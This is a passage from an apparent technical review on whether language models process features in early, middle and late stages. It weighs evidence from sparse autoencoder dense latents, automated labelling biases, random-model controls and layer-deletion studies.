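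Something in this part of the activations therefore causes SAEs to learn dense latents, but it need not be a dense feature. Suppose 200 unrelated features each occur on one token in 500 and all point in roughly the same direction. An SAE could represent them with a single latent that is active on about a third of tokens. Removing that direction would remove both the rare features and the dense latent. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind, and the retraining experiment can't show whether a dense latent is such a mixture or a real dense feature.

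The choice of layer also limits the result, because layer 25 has more dense latents than most layers, including a class that is dense in no other layer. Repeating the experiment at layers such as 3 and 12 would show whether early and middle dense latents depend on the activations in the same way. Even that would only establish that each layer has a dense subspace, not that the subspace's contents change with depth, let alone in stages.

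### Why dense latents come in pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\,\big[\cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)\big]$$

Here *e* and *d* are the encoder and decoder directions. The score is close to 1 if some other latent is nearly opposite in both, because −1 times −1 is 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found no duplicates. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30 percent of tokens. The trend also holds in GPT-2 small, at layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B, and with both TopK and JumpReLU.

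Gao and colleagues had already noticed pairs of opposite latents and considered them a failure of optimisation, in which the rarer latent cancels spurious activations of the denser one. For this to happen, both latents would have to be active on the same token, but *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that paired latents are never active together.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, offers a better explanation. Latents can't have negative activations, so a quantity that varies in both directions needs two latents, one for each side of a midpoint. Dorrell solved the simplest case exactly, an SAE with a penalty on total activation size and data that vary along a single line. When the penalty is small, the result depends on how often the quantity is at its minimum:

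- If it is at its minimum more than half the time, the best solution has one latent.
- Otherwise the best solution has two latents, with opposite decoder directions.

This is because the SAE's bias moves to the median of the data, where the penalty is lowest. If most values equal the minimum, the median is also the minimum, and all the other values lie above it. Otherwise, values lie on both sides. At most half of the values can lie on either side of a median, so neither latent should be active more than half the time. This is consistent with Gemma, where dense latents are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens.

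So the pairing is probably a by-product of training, while the density comes from the data. An SAE whose latents could be negative should need only one latent per quantity, and Dorrell reports second-hand that the pairs disappear in such SAEs. His proof doesn't cover TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, or data with many dimensions, but it fits what others have found in those cases. Because of the pairing, a count of dense latents counts most of the underlying quantities twice.

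According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, retraining an SAE from a different seed gives the same dense subspace but different dense latents. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because dense latents are active together so often that mixtures of the true directions can reconstruct the activations just as well. For example, one SAE might have separate latents for position in the sentence and position in the paragraph, while another has two blends of them. Any classification of individual dense latents will therefore depend partly on the seed.

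### Six classes and their tests

For their classification, Sun and colleagues used one Gemma Scope SAE per layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with 16,384 latents. They defined six classes, each with an automatic test:

| Class | Test | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The latent's direction has a rank correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative, with distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position mostly before layer 10, position in the whole text at all depths |
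| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the latent is active, with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
| Context-binding | Amplifying the latent changes the topic of the model's continuation in the expected direction in over 75 percent of the cases where it changes | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten directions that the unembedding uses least | Last layers |
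| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Dense only at the last layer |
| Principal-component | The latent has a cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | One opposite pair, fairly consistently across layers |

AUC measures how well one thing predicts another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

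The case for abstract dense latents in the middle layers depends on the context-binding class, whose latents stay active over long stretches of text and change in apparent meaning from one text to the next. In one text, a latent at layer 12 was active on facts about casinos, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, one of the two was active on healthcare and the other on press conferences.

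Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by having Gemma continue a text, first normally and then with one latent or the other amplified. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which latent's phrases each continuation resembled. For 11 high-scoring pairs in layers 12 to 17, Gemini labeled 2 to 5 percent of the continuations unclear when the phrases came from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

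This is good evidence that the latents influence what the model writes about. But a latent that distinguishes the current topic from another one in the same text isn't abstract in the way that a latent for "justice" would be, because what it represents depends on the text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these latents could represent some general property that is hard to describe.

Nullspace latents lie largely in directions that contribute almost nothing to the unembedding's output, so they do little to favour one token over another. They can still affect how certain the prediction is, because the model rescales its vector to a standard size just before the unembedding. If the vector has grown in one of these directions, the rescaling shrinks its other components, which brings the scores of all tokens closer together. When Sun and colleagues removed one such direction at layer 25, predictions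 became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed.

The tests for nullspace and alphabet latents both use the unembedding, so they are more likely to pick out latents that act directly on the output. A latent at layer 12 could fail the alphabet test even if it caused later layers to choose a word starting with B. These classes are therefore concentrated near the end of the model partly because of how Sun and colleagues defined them.

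The definition can't fully explain the alphabet result, though. Gemma ties its embeddings, so an early latent that recognises words starting with B should also appear to promote them, which could be enough to meet the definition. Yet the latents that meet it are dense only at the last layer. Even there, only 21 of the 114 alphabet latents are dense. Others cover rarer beginnings, such as "br", so density mostly reflects how common a beginning is.

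Position latents only partly fit the early-middle-late division. In Gemma-2-2B, latents for position within a sentence or paragraph are concentrated in the early layers, but those for position in the whole text appear throughout the model. The two densest latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, at a layer well past the middle, also seem to encode position in the whole text, split between the two.

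The biggest gap is that Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense latents. At layer 25, nullspace latents make up 40 percent of them and alphabet latents 20 percent, so the classes cover about 60 percent there if these two don't overlap. The classes must then cover less than half, on average, in the other layers, so the reported shift from structural to semantic features describes a minority of the dense latents there, and the rest could follow a different pattern.

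### The direction of greatest variance

Principal-component latents are the clearest case of a training effect that varies with depth. In many models, a few tokens, often including the first, have extremely large values in a few dimensions. Researchers call these massive activations. They can make a single direction account for nearly all the variance in a layer.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs from several seeds on the middle layer of ten models. The main direction accounted for 70 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 78 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 99.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, two latents aligned closely with the main direction in every run, which agrees with the pair that Sun and colleagues found using different SAEs.

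The class doesn't carry over well to other models. Four of the ten had one latent closely aligned with the main direction, and five had none. All ten also had between 38 and 106 partly aligned latents, of which at most 2.6 percent had a match in an SAE trained from another seed. Delisle and Tan explain that a TopK SAE can reconstruct the direction equally well with one aligned latent or with several whose other components cancel, so the combination differs between runs.

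To test this, they added a small penalty on the size of the activations when training an SAE for GPT-2. Among the 50 latents whose removal most worsened the model's predictions, the share with a match in another run rose from 6 to 95 percent, while L0 and the reconstruction error barely changed. The dominant direction comes from the model, but how an SAE divides it into latents depends on the training objective.

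In Pythia-1.4B, this effect depends on the layer:

| Layer | Variance along the main direction | Top 50 latents with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93 to 94% | 14% |
| 12 | 93 to 94% | 8% |
| 23 (last) | 11% | 96% |

Anyone who studied only the most influential latents of each layer would find mostly arbitrary ones at layers 3 and 12 and mostly reproducible ones at the end of the model. A change in the training objective could largely remove this difference between layers. The difference should have little effect on a count of all latents, because the partly aligned ones make up only about 1 percent of the dictionary. The partly aligned latents also need not be dense, since in Llama-3.1-8B they are active almost exclusively on the first token.

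### Do the dense subspaces change in steps?

Sun and colleagues also compared layers without using their six classes. For each pair of layers, they took the subspaces spanned by latents active on more than 20 percent of tokens and calculated the median principal angle between them. A small angle means that the two subspaces largely overlap. They describe three clusters:

- Layers 0 to 4 share a similar subspace.
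- Layers 10 to 22 share a different one.
- The last few layers differ sharply from those before them.

The same clusters appeared, with less overlap, when they included all latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

This comparison is stronger evidence than the classes, because it doesn't require anyone to decide what a latent means. It also depends less on the seed, since the dense subspace changes much less between seeds than the latents do.

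However, layers 5 to 9 belong to neither of the first two clusters. The change from one subspace to the other therefore seems gradual, taking about five layers, or a fifth of the model. The change near the output is quicker. The last layers' subspaces are at large angles to those of earlier layers, but this doesn't show that the last layers resemble each other, which they would have to do to form a stage.

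The plateau from layer 10 to layer 22 may exist just because a dense direction stays in the residual stream until some layer cancels it. A randomly initialised model might therefore have long plateaus too, but Sun and colleagues examined only trained models.

The control comparison isn't very informative either. It used 100 random non-dense latents from each layer, and the angles between the layers' subspaces were all near 90 degrees. But the subspaces would hardly overlap even if the two layers had identical dictionaries of 16,384 latents, because each random draw would pick a different 100. The control shows that the overlap between dense subspaces isn't due to chance, but not that dense latents persist through the layers more than others do.

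The number of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23, even though the subspace changes considerably between layers 5 and 10. The number then rises in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4, the number of latents just above the 5 and 10 percent cutoffs spikes briefly, and these are mostly meaningful-word latents. Sun and colleagues attribute the spikes to variability in SAE training, because the spikes don't appear at cutoffs of 20 and 30 percent.

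The uneven L0 of the early Gemma SAEs supports that reading. L0 could also explain part of the rise at layer 25, where L0 reaches 116 after staying between 68 and 83 since layer 5. It can't explain the rise at layer 24, where L0 is still within that range, so the increase near the output probably reflects a real change in the activations.

All the evidence for these clusters comes from Gemma-2-2B, and later work by Dorrell and by Delisle and Tan doesn't repeat the comparison in another model. Gemma may not be typical, since the two Gemma models had the least dominant main directions of the ten models Delisle and Tan examined. In a model like Qwen-2.5-7B, the dense subspaces might change at different depths or not form clusters at all.

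## Can the way features are labelled create the division?

Sun and colleagues could compare dense subspaces without deciding what any latent means, but most versions of the early-middle-late division rely on descriptions of latents, such as "token-level" or "abstract". A dictionary has thousands of latents at each layer, so researchers usually have another language model write the descriptions. If that model's mistakes depend on the layer, the descriptions could show a division that isn't in the features.

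### How automated interpretation works

In the usual procedure, a language model reads a few texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent, and the accuracy of these predictions is the description's score.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses two versions of the scoring step. In detection, the model has to pick out the texts that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model has to pick out the texts where the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Both give an AUC. An older method, simulation, has the model predict the strength of every activation and compares the predictions with the real values, but it takes much more compute.

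These scores measure how well a description predicts activations, so a description can score well and still name the wrong type of feature. Suppose a latent is active only on "small" and the description is "adjectives describing size". If the comparison texts are random, few of them will contain "large" or "tiny", so this description will score nearly as well as "the word 'small'", even though it makes a token-level latent look abstract.

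### Where bias could enter

The labeller usually sees only the texts that activate a latent most strongly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues show it at most 15 texts per latent in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Yet the stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied in GPT-2 are active on average about 4,400 times in a million tokens. A latent that responds strongly to "court" in murder trials and weakly to legal language in general would therefore look narrower than it is.

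If such latents are more common in deep layers, this bias makes those layers look more token-level and the division look weaker. The bias could also exaggerate the division. Balagansky and colleagues suspect that early latents more often respond to several unrelated things. If only one of those things appears in the strongest activations, early latents would look like clean token detectors. Labelling from texts across the whole range of activation strengths would show which effect is larger.

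Descriptions based on activating texts also miss what a latent does to the output. For example, Sun and colleagues found alphabet latents at the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, such as one that promotes words starting with B. The texts that activate such a latent may have little in common except that a word starting with B is likely to come next. A labeller who reads only those texts might report a vague theme or nothing. A count based on such descriptions can't reveal a group of output-related features in the late layers, even if there is one.

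Switching to output-based descriptions near the end of the model would create the opposite problem, because output-related features would then be found only there. Latents at every layer need both input-based and output-based descriptions.

A labeller who knows the layer may also find the type they expect. This is mainly a risk when people do the labelling, as in the browsing by Elhage and colleagues that led to the three-part claim. When a language model does the labelling, the texts alone don't reveal the layer, but activation values would strongly hint at it. Heap and colleagues show three latents from a randomised model, whose strongest activations are 3.4 at layer 0, 22 at layer 4 and 80 at layer 20. Nobody seems to have measured how much knowing the layer changes the labels. An easy test would be to label the same latents twice, once with the true layer number and once with a false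 one.

The instructions can also lead the labeller to expect a certain kind of feature. *Beyond Token Scale* uses a prompt that tells the labeller to describe each latent by topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function, and not to look for a trigger token. This suits the prompt's purpose, which is to describe whole passages of 128 tokens. But if someone used it at every layer, an early latent for the word "goal" might be labelled "sports reports", and the token-level features would not be counted.

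### Labelling without knowing the layer

*Beyond Token Scale* uses a different prompt for its blinded count of semantic features, which is a good template for comparing layers. A latent counts as semantic if one concept fits at least six of ten strong activations and no surface rule is enough to explain them. Surface rules include fixed phrases, names and local syntax, and a latent is classed as surface-level if such a rule alone explains at least eight of the ten. The texts come from ten different documents, and the labeller must ignore general similarity of topic. All 1,000 randomly chosen latents stay in the denominator, including those with no clear meaning. Dropping the unclear ones would distort the comparison if some layers had more of them.

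At layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, 17.2 percent of latents in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE were classed as semantic, compared with 34.8 percent in an SAE trained on activations averaged over longer stretches of text. Because changing the training method can double the share of semantic features at a single layer, a comparison across layers needs to use the same method at every layer.

The count covers only this one layer. A version for comparing layers would need a few changes:

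1. Sample the same number of latents at random from every layer, then shuffle them.
2. Hide the layer number as well as the activation values.
3. Draw texts from the whole range of activation strengths.
4. Label the activating texts and the promoted tokens in separate rounds.
5. Mix in latents from a randomly initialised model as decoys.

The decoys would show how often the labeller finds a concept where the model has learned none. With 1,000 latents per layer, the sampling error on the difference between two layers would be about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect moderate differences between neighbouring layers. With 100 latents, the error would be about 7 points.

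Blind descriptions would also allow a test for stages that doesn't need feature types. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the descriptions of latents, and it distinguished stable latents from unstable ones with an accuracy of 0.88. One could have a model predict each latent's layer in the same way. If the features come in stages, it should confuse layers within a stage but rarely those on opposite sides of a border. If they change gradually, its errors should simply become rarer as the layers get further apart.

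### Autoencoders on models that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues came close to testing whether a random model, which has no learned stages, gets the same depth profile of labels as a trained one. They trained SAEs on five variants of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Variant | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
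| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, made the same way |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before training | The same |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

The noise control should fail, because a token has no consistent vector that a latent could detect.

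All the main SAEs used TopK with 32 active latents and a dictionary 64 times as wide as the model's vectors. Heap and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B describe and score 100 latents from each SAE. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised variants overlap, while the noise control's are near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised variants score somewhat lower, but still much closer to the trained model than to the control.

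A high average score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the features. This undermines a common argument that SAEs find real features at every layer because their descriptions score well at every layer, since descriptions from an SAE on a random model would score well too.

The descriptions themselves may be an even bigger problem for the division. Heap and colleagues print a few latents for each variant with their three strongest texts. The next table shows some from the random models:

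| Variant | Layer | Description, shortened | Active token in the top texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 12 | People who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations | "trainers" |
| Embeddings kept | 12 | Adjectives describing size, or things described by their size | "small" |
| Embeddings kept | 24 | Tasks, responsibilities or jobs | "tasks" |
| Fully re-randomised | 20 | People or entities with authority over something | "Stark" |

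All four features look like detectors for single tokens, but someone who read only the descriptions could call them abstract. The labeller probably saw more than three texts, so some of the descriptions' extra breadth may come from weaker activations. Even so, the examples show that a language model can write an abstract description for a feature that training did not produce. Counts of "abstract" descriptions by layer should therefore be compared with the same counts for a random model.

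### Do random models show the same depth profile?

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. For the top texts of a latent, they calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \ln q_t$$

where *q_t* is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t*. If the latent is active only on "papers", *H* is 0. If its activation is spread evenly over ten tokens, *H* is ln 10, or about 2.3.

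In the trained models, entropy rises with depth, so latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens. In the randomised models, entropy tends to be lower and doesn't rise with depth. This is good evidence that the shift away from single tokens is learned. The SAE settings were the same for every variant, so they can't produce the rise on their own.

The result is also somewhat surprising. Token identity doesn't fade enough with depth in Pythia to change this measure, though one would expect it to fade even in a random transformer.

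Heap and colleagues explain how single-token features could survive in a random network. Suppose a vector *x* is a sum of sparse features, *x = Dz*, where *z* lists their strengths and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx = (WD)z*. The directions change, but the same features are active with the same strengths, so an SAE can find them again. Real layers aren't linear, so they also tried a small random network with a nonlinear step. Its outputs were easy to represent sparsely even when its inputs had no sparse structure. A random network may preserve its input's sparseness, add some of its own, or both. Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more.

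Entropy has clear limits as a measure of abstraction. A latent for "court" in sports reports has an entropy of zero, even though it depends on context. A latent for punctuation has a higher entropy without being abstract. Entropy also rises when a latent responds to unrelated tokens, and it is consistently high in the noise control even though the latents there are meaningless.

Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against fuzzing score for individual latents in several layers of Pythia-6.9B to separate broad features from meaningless ones. In the random models, latents that respond to more tokens generally have worse descriptions. Some latents in the trained model respond to many tokens and still have accurate descriptions, as an abstract feature should. Heap and colleagues don't report the share of such latents at each layer, which would make a better depth profile than entropy alone.

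Their results support the claims that feature types vary with depth and that this variation is learned. They provide little evidence about stages, partly because the SAEs for Pythia-6.9B cover only every fourth layer. They also don't test the late part of the division, because the entropy describes only what activates a latent, and a random model makes no useful predictions, so it has no output-related features to compare.

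The fuzzing scores also vary with depth, and this pattern does look like an artifact. In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores fall with depth in both trained and random variants. Deeper features might be harder to describe because they are more abstract, which could explain the fall in the trained models but not in the random ones. The scores also depend on how much the SAEs are trained. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens instead of the usual 100 million, scores were only slightly lower in the earliest layers but fell sharply with depth.

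Two other random-model controls also indicate that training adds something. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a randomly initialised GPT-2 than in the trained model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own dimensions, without an SAE. Trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and random versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68. An unsupervised search of the three random models found one candidate, in Mistral, and the tokens that activated it had nothing in common. Both controls support the claim that features are learned, but they don't add to the depth profile because neither compares the random models layer by layer.

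### The replies

The paper by Heap and colleagues, first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, set off a debate about whether SAEs learn anything meaningful. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters accepted the results but attributed them to the scoring. One pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to describe, because a language model can easily predict where "activates on this token" will be true. Random models have many such features, so their average score is high.

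Commenters also noted that Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023. Their random one-layer model had many single-token latents, for words such as "span" and "nature". Others were active in seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as code, which the researchers couldn't interpret sensibly. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

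The replies are convincing, and the entropy results support them. Heap and colleagues agree that trained models have more complex features, especially in later layers, and limit their criticism to the average scores. But the replies also suggest that average scores could make comparisons between layers misleading. If single-token latents are the easiest to describe, a layer with more of them will score higher, even if the SAE is no better there.

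### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
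- A frozen encoder keeps its random starting directions, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

At layer 12 of Gemma, descriptions of the latents in a fully trained BatchTopK SAE predicted their activations with an average accuracy of 0.90. The average for the soft-frozen version was 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). These scores come from one run with 200 latents per SAE, so such a small gap could be due to chance.

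The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because a soft-frozen decoder is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *r* is the random start and *u* is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose *u* freely, so the finished latent can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that its starting direction missed completely. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. That rules out a close match, but it leaves room for a great deal of learning.

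Interpretability scores also depend only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and it can learn freely even when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, so the frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for labels. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, so learning does seem to matter, though that is still a notable share of latents with usable descriptions to get from random directions.

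The results on other tests are more mixed. Across the three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons. They were better at isolating a concept in a single latent in 21 of 30, and at editing facts in 20 of 30. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and the SAEs had the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a nested design) recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features, while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent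 of them, but BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

When some features were more frequent than others, almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most common. If real SAEs behave the same way, a depth profile mostly describes the common features of each layer. This could distort the division if the rare features are of different types at different depths. For example, if rare abstract features are already present in early layers, SAEs would miss them there, and abstraction would seem to begin later than it does. The artificial data can't show whether this happens, because they have no layers and their features are active independently.

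The experiments on real activations don't cover any early layers, but the two Gemma layers do allow a small comparison by depth. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well one latent can identify a concept such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. These are the BatchTopK results, where 0.5 is chance:

| SAE | Layer 12 | Layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.806 |
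| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.758 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.730 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.722 |

Accuracy rises with depth in all four and in the JumpReLU versions of the same SAEs. The rise is as large with a frozen encoder, which reads random directions, as in the fully trained SAE, so it probably comes from the model's activations and not from SAE training. These concepts are still becoming easier to detect almost three quarters of the way up the model, where, according to some versions of the division, output-related features should be taking over. With only two layers, we can't tell whether the rise is gradual or abrupt.

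## Do models show stages when no sparse autoencoder is used?

If sparse autoencoders alone produced the early-middle-late division, it should disappear when researchers study a model without them. Researchers can instead delete layers, track where attention goes, or read predictions out of the residual stream partway through the model. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined all three approaches and proposed that language models process text in four stages.

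The study has grown since 2024, and its June 2025 version covers 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Eleven are from the older GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, and the other five are from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. The main results on deleting layers still come from eight GPT-2 and Pythia models.

These methods mostly show what layers do, whereas SAE counts show which features are present. A model could start doing something new at layer 12 while most of the features in its residual stream stay the same, so a boundary between stages in one kind of measurement needn't appear in the other.

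### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues deleted a layer by passing the residual stream from the layer before it straight to the layer after it. They also swapped neighbouring layers, one pair at a time. The altered models still made 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions on a million tokens of varied text.

The main exceptions were at the ends of the network. Deleting the first layer made every model spread its probability over so many tokens that its predictions were nearly useless. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though not in GPT-2. Swapping middle layers did even less damage than deleting them.

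This could suggest a stage in the middle whose layers are interchangeable, but there is another explanation. Suppose that two neighbouring layers add *f(x)* and *g(x)* to the residual stream *x*. In the normal order the result is *x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))*, and after a swap it is *x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))*. If both updates are small, the two results differ by approximately

$$J_g(x)\,f(x) - J_f(x)\,g(x)$$

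where *J* measures how strongly a layer's update responds to a change in its input. The difference is small whenever neither layer responds much to what the other adds, even if the two do completely different work. The robust middle therefore fits a model that refines its vectors gradually just as well as one with stages. A border within this region should appear as one pair of layers whose swap does more damage than the swaps around it. Lad and colleagues don't report such a pair, although two of their four stages meet there.

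Deleting a layer also removes anything that later layers depend on. For example, a layer might add the same vector to every token. This vector carries no information about the text, but later layers were trained with it and could fail without it. Replacing the layer's output with its average would avoid this problem, but Lad and colleagues removed the output entirely to keep the deletions comparable with the swaps.

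The first layer's importance may also be partly due to the architecture. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that the layers of a randomly initialised transformer all add vectors of about the same length, while the residual stream keeps growing. If the added vectors point in unrelated directions, the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of layers. An added vector is then about half as long as the stream after 4 layers and an eighth as long after 64. So even in an untrained model, deleting an early layer should change the residual stream much more than deleting a late one.

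Which layers matter also depends on how the model is tested. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they only compared the probabilities of the possible answers, scores fell much only if they deleted the earliest layers. When the models had to write out their answers, deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops.

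One likely reason is that small errors add up over a long answer. If a model had a 95 percent chance of keeping each token unchanged, it would reproduce a 100-token answer exactly less than 1 percent of the time. Lad and colleagues measured robustness on single predictions, so their result probably understates how much models need their middle layers.

Song and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B depended heavily on a few scattered layers, such as 6, 23 and 35, when solving school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. In the worst case, deleting one layer lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. In layer 35, a few attention heads accounted for most of the drop. Such isolated effects look more like individual mechanisms than stages.

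### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues base their stages on several other measurements as well:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | Deletion does severe damage, and attention goes to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Word meaning becomes easier to detect, with little progress towards a prediction |
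| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote specific tokens appear, and predictions become more certain |
| Residual sharpening | Weakens unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress specific tokens appear, and MLP outputs grow |

The first two stages roughly match the early and middle parts of the SAE-based division, and the last two together match the late part.

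To look for detokenization, Lad and colleagues measured how much each token attends to the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens before it. Attention to nearby tokens is strongest in early layers and gradually weakens with depth. They also found individual heads that assemble words. In one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, the last piece of a word like "refurbishments" attends most strongly to the word's first piece.

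Csordás and colleagues object that the decline in local attention could mean that later layers collect information from further away or that they spread their attention over more tokens. In either case, a gradual decline doesn't show where detokenization ends.

More direct evidence comes from the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer, which Kamoda and colleagues analysed without running the model on any text. Leaving out terms that don't affect the result, the attention score between the current token *i* and an earlier token *j* is

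$$s_{ij} = x_i W x_j^{\top} + b\,x_j^{\top}$$

Each *x* is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, rescaled to a standard size. Multiplying this out gives six terms, one of which depends only on which two tokens are involved. When the current token is "iens", this term favours "sap" and "Al", which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". When it is "Jackson", it favours "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". In the three best of the 12 heads, the term has an AUC of 0.79 to 0.88 for picking out tokens that form a word or phrase with the current one. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens.

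This preference is clearly learned, because random weights would be unlikely to connect "iens" with "sap". It also conflicts with one detail of the four-stage account, in which Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. In GPT-2, that layer already gathers context. Kamoda and colleagues studied only this layer, so their result can't show how far the first stage extends.

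The evidence for feature engineering comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. It was used to predict whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a text about a river and in one about a robbery. Lad and colleagues found that, in every model family, accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle and then falls. This agrees with the idea that middle layers hold more abstract features. But the differences are small, since accuracy stays between about 0.52 and 0.63, and guessing would give 0.5. The rise and fall are also gradual, with no plateau to mark the feature-engineering stage.

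The advantage of middle layers doesn't seem specific to this probe. Csordás and colleagues cite Skean and others, who found that vectors from intermediate layers often work better for other tasks than vectors from the last layer.

Lad and colleagues tracked the model's prediction with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at each layer. The predictions stay very uncertain until about the middle layers, then become steadily more certain. The logit lens probably makes predictions appear later than they form, because it misses the next token if a middle layer encodes it in different directions from those the unembedding reads. The tuned lens, which Lawson and colleagues used to compare layers, is meant to correct for this.

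### Prediction and suppression neurons

Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Applying the unembedding to that vector gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. Lad and colleagues classify neurons by how these effects are distributed, using two standard statistics:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t z_t^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t z_t^4$$

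Here *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *z_t* is the effect on token *t*, after subtracting the average effect and dividing by the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme effects, and skew gives their direction. Suppose a neuron raises the scores of 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. Its kurtosis is about 1,000, compared with 3 for a bell curve, and its skew is about 32. If it lowered those scores instead, the kurtosis would stay the same and the skew would be about −32. Neurons with high kurtosis are prediction neurons if their skew is positive and suppression neurons if it is negative.

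Prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint in all 16 models and are most common at about 85 percent of depth. They become rarer in the final layers, where suppression neurons outnumber them. This is good evidence that output-related components are more common late in the model. SAE training can't have produced the pattern, because the count uses only the model's own weights.

The definition somewhat favours late layers, as do Sun and colleagues' tests for nullspace and alphabet latents, because it misses neurons that affect the output only through later layers. The labels are also less reliable for Llama and Qwen, because their neurons can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, and a "prediction" neuron with a negative activation lowers the scores of its tokens.

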